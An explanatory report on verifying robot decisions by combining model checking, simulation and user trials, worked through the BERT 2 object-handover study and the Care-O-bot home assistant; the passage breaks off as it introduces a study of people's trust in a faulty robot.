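# Combining model checking, simulation and user trials to verify robot decision-making

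## What each method can show and what it misses

Robots that work close to people make decisions in software, such as when a robot arm should let go of a tool or when a driverless car should pull out of a side road. Engineers have three main ways to check such decisions before anyone relies on them. In model checking, a program explores every reachable state of a mathematical model of the robot. In simulation-based testing, the robot's own code runs many times in a simulated world. In a user trial, people interact with the real machine.

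In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a small survey of practitioners, simulation-based testing was among the most common methods, at 20%, and automated analysis of models was the least common, at 3%; 34 people answered the question. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of research on robot testing, describes teams that simulate during development and use real-world tests for validation. Adding model checking to these two methods is less common. *Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?*, by Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues, argued for combining all three because each makes up for some of what the others lack.

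Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Under NASA's systems engineering handbook, the engineer has to prove that the product meets each requirement, written as a "shall" statement, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation means checking that the stated requirements are what users and others affected need. A robot that never hands anything over would pass verification against a rule about not letting go too early, but it would fail validation because its users need it to hand things over. The literature uses the terms more loosely. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, count a test with physical robots as validation, but by these definitions it is verification, because they measured whether the robots kept a stated requirement to stay clear of a fire exit.

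### One requirement, written three ways

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) uses a small example in which a robot passes parts to a person during table assembly. The robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid upper body at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. It picks up an object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person should then look at the object, take hold of it and pull gently. The robot uses its sensors to compute three yes-or-no values: whether the person is looking at the object (gaze), whether someone is pulling on it (pressure) and whether the person's hand is on it (location). It should let go only if all three are "yes".

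In plain English, the requirement is that the robot must not hand over the object if the person is not ready. Someone watching the robot live or on video can check this directly, using ordinary judgement about what "ready" means.

For a simulator, the sentence has to become code. An assertion is a condition that must hold at some point in a program's run, and an assertion monitor is a small program that watches a run and reports whether the robot kept a requirement. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, wrote such a monitor for the same handover task. Simplified, it amounts to this:

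```
when the sensors report:
    if not (gaze_ok and pressure_ok and location_ok):
        watch the next 2 seconds
        assert not object_released
```

The monitor stays idle until a reading indicates that the person is not ready. It then records a fail if the robot releases the object within two seconds, and a pass if it does not. If no reading ever indicates that the person is not ready, the run yields no verdict rather than a pass.

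A model checker needs a formula in temporal logic, a kind of logic with operators for time. This is the version that Webster and colleagues used, with their longer conditions shortened to two names:

```
P=? [ G ( not ready  =>  not handed_over ) ]
```

Here `ready` means that gaze, pressure and location are all correct, and `handed_over` means any attempt to release the object, successful or not. The arrow means "if … then". G ("always") means that the condition after it must hold now and in every later state along a path, which is one possible history of the model. It suits safety requirements, where something bad must never happen. F ("eventually") means that the condition must hold at some point on the path. It suits liveness requirements, where something good must eventually happen, such as the robot letting go once the person is ready.

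Putting P in front of a formula makes the model checker compute how likely the property is to hold, rather than only whether it is true or false. The notation is explained in *The P operator*, a manual page for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker that Webster and colleagues chose. With `P=?`, the tool returns the probability that a path satisfies the formula in brackets. With a threshold, as in `P>=0.95 [ F handed_over ]`, it checks whether that probability is at least 95%. To check a property without probabilities, an engineer can write `A [ G … ]`, which means "always, along all paths". If the property is false, the tool produces a counterexample, which is a path to a state where the condition fails, according to PRISM's *Non-probabilistic Properties*.

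These versions don't mean quite the same thing. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that a simulated run ends, so "always" in an assertion monitor can only mean "until the run stopped". The meaning of "ready" also varies. In the formula, it refers to what the modelled person is doing. Webster and colleagues defined it in their simulator by the sensor readings, so if a faulty sensor reported a pull that never happened and the robot let go, the monitor would register no violation. In the user trial, a human observer judged readiness. Each definition is defensible, but they give different results exactly when a sensor is wrong.

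### Every state of a small model

A model for this purpose is usually a finite automaton. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in a tutorial that its states represent the possible configurations of the system, and its transitions the ways the system can change. The handover model had about 300 lines of PRISM code, with separate modules for the robot, the person, the sensors and a clock, and its final version had 15,623 states. Building it on a laptop took 69.4 seconds, and checking the formula above took 0.002 seconds. The check covers every sequence of events possible in the model, so if any of them led to an early release, the probability would come out below 1.

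Model checking gave a probability of exactly 1.0, but the model's assumptions make this result weaker than it seems. Webster and colleagues modelled what they called the typical use case, in which the person never loses interest and always gets gaze, grip and hand position right. They also gave false sensor reports of readiness a probability of zero. The logic is sound, but the model's 15,623 states do not include the dangerous case, in which a sensor reports that the person is ready when they are not.

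In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) stress that any guarantee is relative to a specification, which brings assumptions and abstractions with it. A proof about a model is therefore not a proof about the robot. They also see a benefit in writing a formal model, because it forces engineers to state what they assume about the person and the surroundings. But model checking can't establish whether those assumptions are true. Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) likewise argue, in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, that only evidence from outside a proof can validate its unproved premises.

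Missing detail can sometimes be added to a model, but each new variable multiplies the number of states, and the model soon becomes too large for the computer to check. One requirement for the robot BERT 2 limits the speed of its hand to 250 mm per second within 10 cm of a person. Webster and colleagues could not write this requirement as a formula because their PRISM model contained no distances or speeds, and they judged it more practical to rely on simulation and experiment.

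### Samples from a larger one

A simulator can model distances, speeds, friction and falling objects, and it can run the robot's actual control code. BERT 2's code ran in Gazebo, a physics simulator, where the researchers modelled the person as just a floating head and hand. However, each run is a single sample from an unlimited number of possible runs. A run took about 69 seconds on average, roughly as long as building the whole formal model.

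Simulation results therefore depend heavily on which runs the engineers pick. Araiza-Illan and colleagues borrowed a four-part procedure from microchip design: a generator that creates tests, a driver that runs them in the simulator, a checker made of assertion monitors, and a collector that records coverage. Coverage is the share of the possible behaviour, or of the requirements, that a set of tests has exercised. They measured it by the lines of robot code that ran and by the monitors that the tests triggered.

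Their results show that counting passes can be misleading. They ran 100 tests built from random human actions, and another 100 in which they constrained the sequence so that the robot was switched on at the start. The monitor for "not ready, no release", which checks that the robot does not let go too early, reached a verdict in 33 of the unconstrained tests and 87 of the constrained ones, and every verdict was a pass. But coverage data showed that the code that opens the gripper to release the object never ran in any of the 200 tests, so all 120 passes came from tests in which the robot never let go. The researchers then used a model checker to find paths leading to the situations they cared about, and turned those paths into tests. Four such tests triggered all five of their monitors, including the one for a proper release.

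Only the random tests produced the case in which the person activates the robot so late that the run ends before the robot has decided anything. Nobody had planned for this case, and it left one of the monitors without a verdict.

Good coverage of a simulated world does not show how closely that world resembles the real one. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) measured this gap for the LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that steers by feeding camera images to a neural network. They added patches of noise to the images and recorded whether the robot left its track, both in the Gazebo simulator and on the physical robot. Sixty patterns of noise, each simulated twice, gave 120 comparisons. The physical robot failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulated run failed, and in 28 of the 59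 where the simulated run looked safe.

These results don't cleanly measure the simulator's errors, because the simulated track was a large oval, while the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns that left the real robot less room to recover. The noise patterns also came from a search for disturbances that make the robot fail, so nobody should expect almost half of clean simulated runs to fail on the real robot in ordinary driving. It is still useful to know that a failure in simulation was strong evidence of a real one, while a clean run was only weak evidence of safety.

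### A few runs of the real thing

A user trial removes most of the guesswork about sensors, motors and hands. It also suits requirements that are hard to express in code, such as whether people are satisfied with the robot. But trials are slow and expensive, they need ethical approval when volunteers take part, and some situations are too rare or too risky to stage. In the BERT 2 trial, ten volunteers each did ten handovers, after practising until they had managed three successful ones in a row.

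Those 100 tests did not show whether the robot met the requirement about readiness. The volunteers were told to complete the handover and the observers judged them ready every time, so the condition "if the person is not ready" never came up. A trial of this requirement would need some volunteers to look away or withdraw a hand at the critical moment. The gap also affected the formal model, because its zero rate for false reports of readiness came from this same trial, in which no false report could have occurred.

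Across the three methods, coverage falls steeply as realism increases. Abeywickrama and colleagues studied five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom and must keep out of a zone beside the fire exit. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one and 5 with physical robots. Robots entered the forbidden zone in all three settings. A robot was in the zone for an average of 46 seconds of each 200-second run in the detailed simulation and 73 seconds in the physical trials. The researchers had expected some variation, since the robots wander at random and small inaccuracies in a simulation accumulate. Five physical trials are too few to show how much of the difference is due to chance.

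### Comparing the results

Webster and colleagues propose applying all the methods to the same requirement and comparing the results, an approach they call corroborative verification and validation. In their scheme, each method relies on a system model and a requirement model, both of which somebody had to build. The system model is the version of the robot and its surroundings that the method examines, which can be a formal model, a simulator or a test rig. A test rig counts as a model because a laboratory with trained volunteers stands in for a factory. The requirement model is the form in which the method states the requirement, which can be a formula, an assertion or plain text. Plain text can express almost anything but is ambiguous, while a formula is exact but may specify the wrong condition. For example, their own formulas treat the release of the object as a successful handover,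 although the person might drop it a moment later.

If separately produced pieces of evidence about one requirement agree, they corroborate each other. If they disagree, Webster and colleagues look for the cause in three places:

- A system model may be inaccurate, like a formal model in which the gripper never loses its hold.
- A requirement model may be wrong, like an assertion that equates "the person is ready" with "the sensors report that the person is ready".
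- A tool may be at fault, through a bug or a numerical approximation.

The engineers correct the errors they find and run the checks again. They can use the methods in any order, though it makes sense to start with the cheap ones and pay for trials once the obvious errors are gone. This procedure brought three conflicting figures for BERT 2's rate of successful handovers into agreement at about 88%.

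Schwammberger and colleagues observe that in everyday use, evidence corroborates a claim if it is consistent with it. They would like to move towards the philosopher Karl Popper's stricter sense, in which a claim earns support by surviving a real attempt to refute it. They suggest, among other things, aiming simulated tests at the edges of the assumptions a proof rests on. For BERT 2, the obvious test would be a case where the person is not ready but a sensor reports that they are.

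Combining methods in robotics often means verifying each part of a system with the method that suits it. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to the software of a simulated version of NASA's Mars rover. It uses one model checker for the program that picks the next destination, another for the messages between software components, and a theorem prover for the link between the decision program and its readings of wind and radiation. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) extends the idea by giving each component a written contract, which guides verification by whatever method suits that component.

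Checking each part of a robot with a different method is sensible, since a tool for checking decisions is of little use on message passing. But it mostly yields only one piece of evidence per part. If the engineers misread what a component should do, a flawless check of another component will not reveal the mistake. The rover study has one exception, where one method partly corroborated another. While the simulation ran, a monitor checked whether the theorem prover's assumptions about wind and radiation held in the running system.

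### Requirements that come from norms

BERT 2's requirements mostly concern physical safety and completing the task. A normative constraint is a requirement from law, ethics or social custom about what the robot ought or ought not to do. For example, Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code requires a driver to wait for a gap big enough to join the road safely. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention another example, that a robot in conversation should not interrupt the person speaking.

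Such constraints might need different treatment because translating them into formulas can lose more of their meaning. Schwammberger and colleagues illustrate their logic for traffic rules by representing a safe gap as a stretch of free road longer than the car. A computer can check this condition, but the condition omits how fast the next vehicle is approaching, which surely affects whether the gap is safe. Norms also have exceptions that nobody lists in advance, such as when a robot interrupts people to warn them of a fire. A user trial can show whether people mind being interrupted, but that may not settle whether the robot should have interrupted them.

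## The BERT 2 handover: three methods brought to one success rate

Webster and colleagues chose a simple task, a robot passing a part to a person, so that they could trace each disagreement between their three methods to its cause. At first, the handover success rate was 100% in the formal model, 80% in the simulator and 88% in the user trial. The final rates were 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%. The work in between exposed faults in the robot and in the models. The final agreement is much less informative, because the team had fed the trial's numbers into the other two methods.

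### The task and the eight requirements

BERT 2 should let go of the part only when gaze, pressure and location are all correct. Gaze and location come from Vicon, a system that tracks optical markers. It measures the position and angle of the person's head, a rough guide to where they are looking, and whether their hand is on the part. For pressure, the robot detects small changes in the position of its own fingers when someone takes the weight. If the three conditions are not all met within a time limit, the robot should end the handover and keep hold of the part.

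The team wrote eight requirements, drawing on international safety standards for industrial, personal care and collaborative robots:

1. Enough handovers succeed: at least 95% in a factory (requirement 1a), or at least 60% in a research laboratory (1b).
2. The robot does not hand over the object if the person is not ready.
3. The robot does hand it over if the person is ready.
4. The robot reaches a decision within a set time.
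5. Every attempt ends in a release, a refusal or a timeout.
6. The robot does not close its hand when the person is too close.
7. The robot starts at restricted speed.
8. The robot's hand moves at less than 250 mm per second within 10 cm of the person.

The two thresholds are the team's estimates of acceptable productivity in a hypothetical factory. The team used requirement 1 to compare the methods because a percentage can show differences that a yes-or-no result would hide. Almost any fault, expected or not, would also lower the success rate.

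### 100% in the model, 80% in the simulator

The PRISM model had nine modules. One covered the person's decisions, three covered the person's gaze, grip and hand position, and four represented the robot and its three sensors. The last tracked time, adding ten seconds for moving the robot's hand, five for grasping the object and a tenth of a second for each sensor reading. Webster and colleagues had no measurements of the sensors at this stage, so they guessed that each would be right 95% of the time.

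PRISM then calculated a 0.9999948 probability that a handover eventually succeeds, or about five failures in a million. The probability is this high because the modelled robot keeps taking readings until all three conditions hold, and gives up only after 100 seconds. Each of the three sensors is wrong one time in 20, so the chance that all three are right at once is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If each round of readings has a 14% chance of going wrong, the chance of six bad rounds in a row is below one in 100,000. On this evidence, BERT 2 met even the factory threshold.

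The simulator combined Gazebo with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for robot software. While watching some early runs, the researchers noticed that the object sometimes fell out of the robot's hand. Nobody had considered this possibility, and it exposed a weakness in their assertion monitor for successful handovers. The monitor began checking only after the sensors had reported that the person was ready, so it could miss an object that fell before then. They rewrote it to start earlier. In simplified form, the new version is:

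```
when the robot grasps the object:
    until sensing ends:
        assert object_in_hand
    assert sensors_ok
    wait for the robot's decision
    assert object_released
```

With this monitor in place, 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. The gap between 100% and 80% arose mainly because the robot never drops anything in the model, whereas in simulation it dropped the object about 20% of the time. Neither figure came from the real robot, so comparing them could not show which was closer to its actual success rate.

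The team settled this with a simple hardware test. They had BERT 2 pick up and carry the object 100 times without handing it to anyone, and it lost its grip three times. The abstract model's assumption of 0% was therefore much closer than the detailed simulator's 20%. The simulator's extra detail made it less accurate on this point because it needed values for weight, friction and joint strength, and some of those values were defaults or placeholders.

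Both methods still put the success rate above the 60% needed for a laboratory, and the simulator's figure was probably too low because of its poor grip. The researchers judged this enough to justify a trial with people.

### Ten volunteers and twelve failures

Of the ten volunteers, four were postdoctoral roboticists, three were postgraduate robotics students, one was a robotics entrepreneur and two had no experience with robots. The volunteers needed between three and six practice runs to reach three successes in a row. In each of the 100 handovers that followed, the robot started from a random pose. The object's position was fixed but its orientation was random, which could affect how well the cameras tracked it and where people put their hands. An operator passed on the volunteers' spoken signals by pressing a key, so the trial did not test speech recognition.

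Eighty-eight handovers succeeded, enough to meet the laboratory threshold but not the factory one. Webster and colleagues reviewed the videos and sensor logs to find out why the other 12 had failed. The robot dropped the object twice. In seven cases it failed to detect the volunteer's pull, which was gentler than in other handovers. In the remaining three, the tracking system briefly lost the object and reported it in the wrong place, so the robot did not detect that the volunteer's hand was on it.

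Four volunteers succeeded every time, while two accounted for seven of the 12 failures. One of these two had no experience with robots, but the other, a postdoctoral roboticist, had the most failures. The team found no significant effect of experience, and no sign that people improved over their ten handovers. They acknowledge that a larger group might reveal weak effects, but with ten people, even a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. If some people habitually pull more gently than others, a different ten volunteers might produce a noticeably different success rate.

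The researchers calculated each fault's rate by dividing the number of handovers in which it occurred by the number in which it could have occurred. Excluding the two drops, the sensors could have failed in 98 handovers. The robot missed a pull in 7 of these (7.1%) and a hand position in 3 (3.1%). These rates are per handover, which caused trouble when the team put them into the formal model.

### Tuning the simulator

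Webster and colleagues then adjusted the simulator to reproduce the faults seen in the trial. They improved the simulated grip by using more realistic values for the object's physical properties and the limits of the robot's joints. They made the simulated tracking system misplace the object in 3.1% of its readings. The recordings did not show how hard the volunteers had pulled, so the team lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 newton, until the robot missed pulls about as often as in the trial.

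They then ran 500 simulated handovers, of which 439 succeeded, or 87.8%. The individual faults compare as follows:

| Fault | User trial | Tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Object dropped | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | 8 of 499 (1.6%) |
| Gaze missed | 0 of 98 | 0 of 491 |
| Pull missed | 7 of 98 (7.1%) | 32 of 491 (6.5%) |
| Hand position missed | 3 of 98 (3.1%) | 21 of 491 (4.2%) |
| Software crash | 0 of 100 | 1 of 500 (0.2%) |

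The simulator's faults add up to 62, but only 61 runs failed, so one run probably had two faults.

The overall success rates differ by 0.2 percentage points, but the rates for single faults differ by up to 1.1 points. The simulator produced too few drops and missed pulls but too many missed hand positions, and these errors partly cancelled out. The team acknowledges that the overall match makes the simulator look somewhat more accurate than it is. The 3.1% setting for the tracking system is also odd, because it was a rate per handover in the trial but the simulator applied it to individual readings. That might explain the extra missed hand positions, although 21 cases where about 15 were expected could also be chance.

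The software crash was new. The robot's control code tried to connect to the motion planner, the module that works out how to move the arm, and got no response within two seconds. The code had no instructions for this situation, so it stopped. The computer running the simulation may have been overloaded, and the real robot might never crash this way. The researchers could not rule out such a crash on the real robot, however, so they counted it as a real fault.

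Finding the fault took many runs of the actual code. A fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has only about an 18% chance of appearing in a trial of 100. The formal model could not have revealed it because its rules described a robot whose software always worked.

### Repairing the model

The formal model still gave a success rate of almost 100%. Webster and colleagues first replaced their guesses about the sensors with the rates from the trial, but this only changed the result from 0.9999948 to 0.9999954, because the model used the data incorrectly.

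The model mistakenly treated the trial's failures per handover as failures per reading. It assumed that each reading was independent of the one before, so a sensor that missed a pull had a 92.9% chance of detecting it at the next reading, and a missed pull almost never ruined a handover. In the trial, every missed pull on the list had ruined one. This makes sense if the cause was a person pulling too gently, since a pull too weak to register would probably still be too weak a tenth of a second later.

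The team changed the model so that each sensor took only one reading per handover and kept that value, which required one extra true-or-false variable per sensor in PRISM. The success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding a 2% chance of gripper failure lowered it to 88.2%, and then adding a 0.2% chance of the software crash lowered it to 88.0%.

Changing the model from many readings per handover to one mattered far more than using the measured rates. With one reading and the original guess of 95% for each sensor, the model would have given about 86%, which is within three points of the trial's result, without using any data from the trial.

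### Why the figures had to match

The final figure does not require a model checker. It is the chance that none of the four faults occurs:

```
0.9286 × 0.9694 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.8804
```

The first two numbers are the chances that the robot detects the pull (91 of 98) and the hand position (95 of 98). The third is the chance that the gripper works, and the fourth is the chance that the software does not crash. The first three come directly from the trial, and the fourth comes from the simulator. Multiplying the first two gives 90.0%, including the third gives 88.2%, and including the fourth gives 88.0%, which matches each step of the repair.

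The trial's success rate is made up of the same parts. The robot kept its grip in 98 of 100 handovers, and its sensors worked in 88 of those 98, so 88 of 100 succeeded. In the model, missed pulls and missed hand positions are independent, so both can occur in the same handover. This raises the model's result by about 0.2 percentage points, and the crash rate happens to lower it by almost the same amount. Otherwise the model returns the number the team put in. If the volunteers had succeeded only 70 times, the same procedure would have given roughly 71% or 72%, and the methods would again have seemed to agree.

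Webster and colleagues report the average of their three results as 87.9% ± 0.1%. The ±0.1% describes how close the three figures are to each other after the team fitted two of them to the third. The uncertainty in the robot's true success rate is much larger, because the team ran only 100 real handovers.

They also write that the agreement increases confidence that the trial's results are correct. This seems doubtful, since any mistake in the trial's figures would have passed into the tuned simulator and the revised model. In an early version of the same study, *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) concluded more modestly that the agreement gives confidence in the formal model as a correct interpretation of the handover. This is easier to defend, because the model now includes every type of fault seen in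 the trial and combines them sensibly. The agreement doesn't show whether the model could predict anything new. The researchers could have checked this by fitting the model to some of the volunteers and predicting the results of the others, or by predicting what would happen with a heavier object.

The comparison was most useful while the figures still differed. If the team had stopped after the first round of model checking, they would have concluded that BERT 2 was reliable enough for a factory. The differences led them to the dropped objects, the late-starting monitor and the confusion between readings and handovers. These findings also led to recommendations to filter the sensor readings so that a momentary error would not decide the outcome, improve the grip or the planning of arm movements, and give the software a way to recover from faults.

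### A person who is not ready

Requirement 2, that the robot must not hand the object to someone who is not ready, is one of the more important safety requirements, but all three methods leave it largely untested. The trial included no unready volunteers, and the formal model's 100% result assumes that the person is always ready and that no sensor wrongly detects readiness.

In the model's first version, each sensor had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting readiness. Webster and colleagues reduced this to zero when they entered the trial's data, which is arguably a worse assumption than the original guess. The early version of the study notes that PRISM proved this formula "trivially", whereas the formulas for requirements 3 to 5 each took at least 17 seconds to check.

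The simulator almost certainly does not fill this gap. Its monitor for requirement 2 produced a result in 53 of the 500 runs, and the robot passed in all 53. But the simulated person stayed engaged and did everything correctly in every run, while the simulated sensors missed 32 pulls and 21 hand positions, which also makes 53. The passes were therefore almost certainly cases in which the person was ready and the robot failed to detect it. The monitor used the sensor readings to classify the person as ready or not, so it counted each refusal as the correct treatment of an unready person.

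In the trial, human observers counted the same kind of event against the robot. They recorded ten violations of requirement 3, which says that a ready person should get the object, in cases where the volunteer was looking at the object and pulling on it but the robot did not let go. The simulator recorded no violations of this requirement. Webster and colleagues traced the difference to the definition of "ready" in their monitors. They said the monitors would need changing for a fuller check, but did not change them in this study.

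Some of the same researchers had tested requirement 2 more thoroughly in an earlier paper, *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015). In 100 tests, the simulated person ignored the handover procedure and acted at random, and the monitor returned a verdict in 30 of them. In another 100, the person always activated the robot, and the monitor returned a verdict in 94. It found no violations.

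The researchers also listed 33 combinations of what the person might do and how the robot might respond, including all eight combinations of right and wrong gaze, pressure and location. Thirteen of the 33 should never happen if the code is correct, such as a release when the person is looking away, and none of them did. This is good evidence that the control code prevents the robot from letting go when the sensors report a problem. However, the study's requirement was about what the robot senses, so it did not cover sensor errors.

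The danger of a false sensor report depends on how many readings the robot takes. Suppose someone is holding and pulling the object but looking away, and the gaze sensor wrongly reports eye contact in 5% of readings. A robot that takes a single reading would let go too early 5% of the time. If it kept checking until its sensors reported all three conditions, as in the first version of the model, the chance of an early release would reach about 64% after 20 independent readings. The same repeated checking made successful handovers almost certain in that model.

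The repaired model allows only one sensor reading. The team chose this design because it reproduced the success rate with people who were ready, but it may not describe the robot correctly with someone who is not. Other researchers could investigate this by adding a distracted person and a realistic rate of false reports to the PRISM files that Webster and colleagues published in 2018. The trial recordings, which Western and colleagues released in 2019, could help show how sensor readings vary within a single handover.

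### The remaining requirements

Webster and colleagues did not try to bring the methods into agreement on requirements 2 to 8. The table gives the model's probabilities and the number of passes among the simulated runs and real handovers that produced a verdict. For requirements 4 to 8, recording errors caused up to seven of the missing verdicts in the trial.

| Requirement | Formal model | Tuned simulator | User trial |
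|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Handovers succeed | 88.0% | 439 of 500 | 88 of 100 |
| 2. Not ready: no handover | 100% | 53 of 53 | no verdicts |
| 3. Ready: handover | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| 4. Decision in time | 100% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| 5. Release, refusal or timeout | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| 6. No closing of hand near person | not checked | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| 7. Restricted speed at start | not checked | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
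| 8. Slow within 10 cm of person | not checked | no verdicts | 90 of 90 |

The three results for requirement 3 differ because each method measured something slightly different. The modelled person is always ready, so the model's figure is the same as the overall success rate. The trial's figure leaves out the two handovers in which the robot dropped the object. The simulator's perfect score relies on sensor readings to determine who was ready, and it includes seven handovers that failed. Given how the team wrote the two monitors, these must be runs in which the object slipped out of the robot's hand too early and the robot still carried out the release action.

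For requirement 4, the simulator counted the crash as a violation because the robot never reached a decision. The formal model contains the same crash but still gives 100%. Its formula requires the release to happen within two seconds only once the robot has found the person to be ready, so it counts as satisfied if the software crashes before that point. The formula for requirement 5 has no such condition, so the crash lowers its result to 99.8%. When the team added the crash to the list of permitted outcomes, the result rose to 100%, which confirmed that nothing else was causing violations.

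The results for requirement 6 show that testing with a cooperative person can hide failures. The robot passed every check in the tuned simulator and the trial. But in earlier tests by Araiza-Illan and colleagues, where the simulated people acted at random, the robot closed its hand within 5 cm of the person's hand in 2 of the 46 tests that checked for this. In the early version of the handover study, Webster and colleagues also checked a formula for requirement 6 and obtained a probability of only 92.5%. They had expected less than 100% because BERT 2 has no proximity sensor and cannot hold back when someone is too close. The published version omits this result and states that the model could not represent the requirement.

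The published paper is inconsistent on requirement 7. The text gives 78 violations in 98 handovers, while the results table gives 78 passes and 20 violations. The table is almost certainly right, because the violations are also described in the text as occasional. If so, the robot moved too fast at the start in 20% of real handovers and 13% of simulated ones. These rates match less closely than the success rates, but the match is better evidence because the team did not tune the simulator to reproduce speed faults. Araiza-Illan and colleagues had also found the problem in their earlier simulator, where the robot broke the speed limit in all 204 tests and, in one of them, hit the person while moving too fast.

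The results for requirement 8 are harder to reconcile. In the tuned simulator, the robot never came within 10 cm of the person, so the check was never triggered. The real robot passed all 90 checks. In the earlier simulator, 98 of the 100 random tests triggered the check, and the robot failed all 98. Perhaps that simulator let the arm move faster than the real joints can, since the later tuning included more realistic joint limits. The trial result also has a weakness, because the monitors took their distances and speeds from the robot's own sensors. Webster and colleagues recommend using independent sensors in real-world checks and adding a speed limit to the movement that resets the robot.

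## A home assistant robot: what user trials found that the formal model left out

The BERT 2 handover was the manufacturing scenario of a larger British project, Trustworthy Robotic Assistants. In the project plan by Amirabdollahian and colleagues, engineers turn users' needs into a specification, which includes assumptions about how people will behave. They use model checking to test the design against the specification, simulation to test the robot's software against both, and a user trial to test the finished robot against the original needs. The University of Liverpool took on the formal verification, the Bristol Robotics Laboratory the simulation and the University of Hertfordshire the user trials, as Dixon outlined in *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*.

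The project's home scenario was set in Hertfordshire's Robot House, an ordinary three-bedroom house near Hatfield. More than 50 sensors there detect events such as someone opening the fridge or sitting down on the sofa. Its robots include the Care-O-bot, a commercially available "robot butler" with an arm, a tray, coloured lights and a synthetic voice. The Liverpool team checked whether this robot follows people's instructions. The Hertfordshire team found a separate problem, that people do almost anything a robot tells them to do.

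### Turning the robot's rules into a model

The Care-O-bot chooses its actions with 31 if-then rules stored in a database. In simplified form, the rule about the fridge door is:

```
if    fridge open for more than 30 seconds
      and user_alerted is false
then  move to living room
      say "The fridge door is open!"
      cancel the goals: charger, table, sofa
      offer the choices: go to kitchen, wait here
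      set user_alerted to true
```

The robot follows one rule at a time. If the conditions of several rules hold, it picks the one with the highest priority. Answering the doorbell has priority 70, the fridge alert 60 and going to the kitchen 40. Some rules are interruptible, so the robot abandons them partway through if a higher-priority rule starts to apply. It can abandon a trip to the kitchen, for example, but it always finishes a fridge alert.

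In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated these rules by hand for a model checker called NuSMV. Their model had variables for the rule in progress, the step it had reached, and the robot's location, speech and goals. They left out waits of a minute or less and divided a one-hour timer into 15-minute intervals, because finer timing would have enlarged the model. It had 130,593 reachable states. It did not include a person, but the doorbell, fridge and television could change at any moment.

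In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) instead rewrote the rules in Brahms, a language for describing how people and machines work together, and used an existing program to translate the result for the model checker SPIN. Their model did include a person, who could do one of six things each hour between noon and 9 pm: watch television, go to the living room, go to the kitchen, send the robot to either room, or do nothing.

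### One instruction, two results

Both teams checked the requirement that the robot eventually reaches the kitchen if the person tells it to go there. This was true in the Brahms model and false in the NuSMV model. The two models also gave opposite results for the requirement that, once someone has been sitting on the sofa for an hour with the television on, the robot comes over and suggests watching it together.

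Dixon and colleagues explain the difference by comparing their model with an early version of the Brahms model. In that version, the doorbell never rang, only one rule could apply at a time, and there were no priorities or interruptions. In Dixon and colleagues' model, the doorbell might ring just as the robot sets off for the kitchen, and the robot would answer the door instead. They had correctly predicted this result and those for the other six properties they checked. Three of the seven properties were true, including the property that the robot always delivers the fridge alert once it has selected that rule.

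Some of the failures might be far-fetched, such as a doorbell that rings every time the robot starts to move, but the fridge rule suggests a more ordinary one. If someone sends the robot to the sofa when the fridge has been open for 29 seconds, the alert takes over a second later, and one of its steps cancels the goal of going to the sofa. Unless another rule restores that goal, the robot drops the instruction. Dixon and colleagues did not check this case, while in the Brahms model the robot always reaches the sofa when told to.

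Webster and colleagues put their effort into making the person more realistic. They had sensor records of someone who lived in the house for four and a half days, and they used them to build three more versions of the model. One replays the first 21 hours exactly. Another lets the person choose freely among 26 activities, and the last allows activities to overlap, which gives 133 combinations. These are the figures for the kitchen requirement:

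| Model of the person | States | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six options | 302,160 | 10 seconds | true |
| Replay of 21 hours | 114,501 | 8 seconds | true |
| 26 activities | 1,122,836 | 107 seconds | true |
| 133 combinations | 4,470,619 | 872 seconds | true |

Webster and colleagues argue that the four versions together give more assurance than any one of them. They do give some extra assurance, but the number of states grew almost fifteenfold without changing any result, whereas a much smaller model with no person in it changed two. Modelling the person in more detail helps little if the important events come from elsewhere, such as the front door.

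Webster and colleagues describe one result as showing that the robot will always remind the person to take their medication at 5 pm, but the formula requires only that the robot will come to believe that the medicine is due. In the rule set that Dixon and colleagues published, the 5 pm medicine rule has priority 50 and is interruptible, so a visitor or an open fridge could interrupt the reminder. Neither study checked whether the robot always finishes it.

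Translating the robot's rules into a formal model by hand is slow and can introduce errors, and engineers have to repeat the work whenever the rules change. *CRutoN* (Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, 2017) therefore presents a tool that generates the model automatically from the rules. This removes copying mistakes, but people still have to decide what the robot's surroundings can do and which properties to check.

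### Orange juice in a plant pot

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, studied how people respond to a robot that makes mistakes. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came to the Robot House one at a time, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and the friend's robot received them. The robot was probably not the Care-O-bot, since the University of Hertfordshire's press release about the study, *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, shows Sunflower, a robot built at the university.

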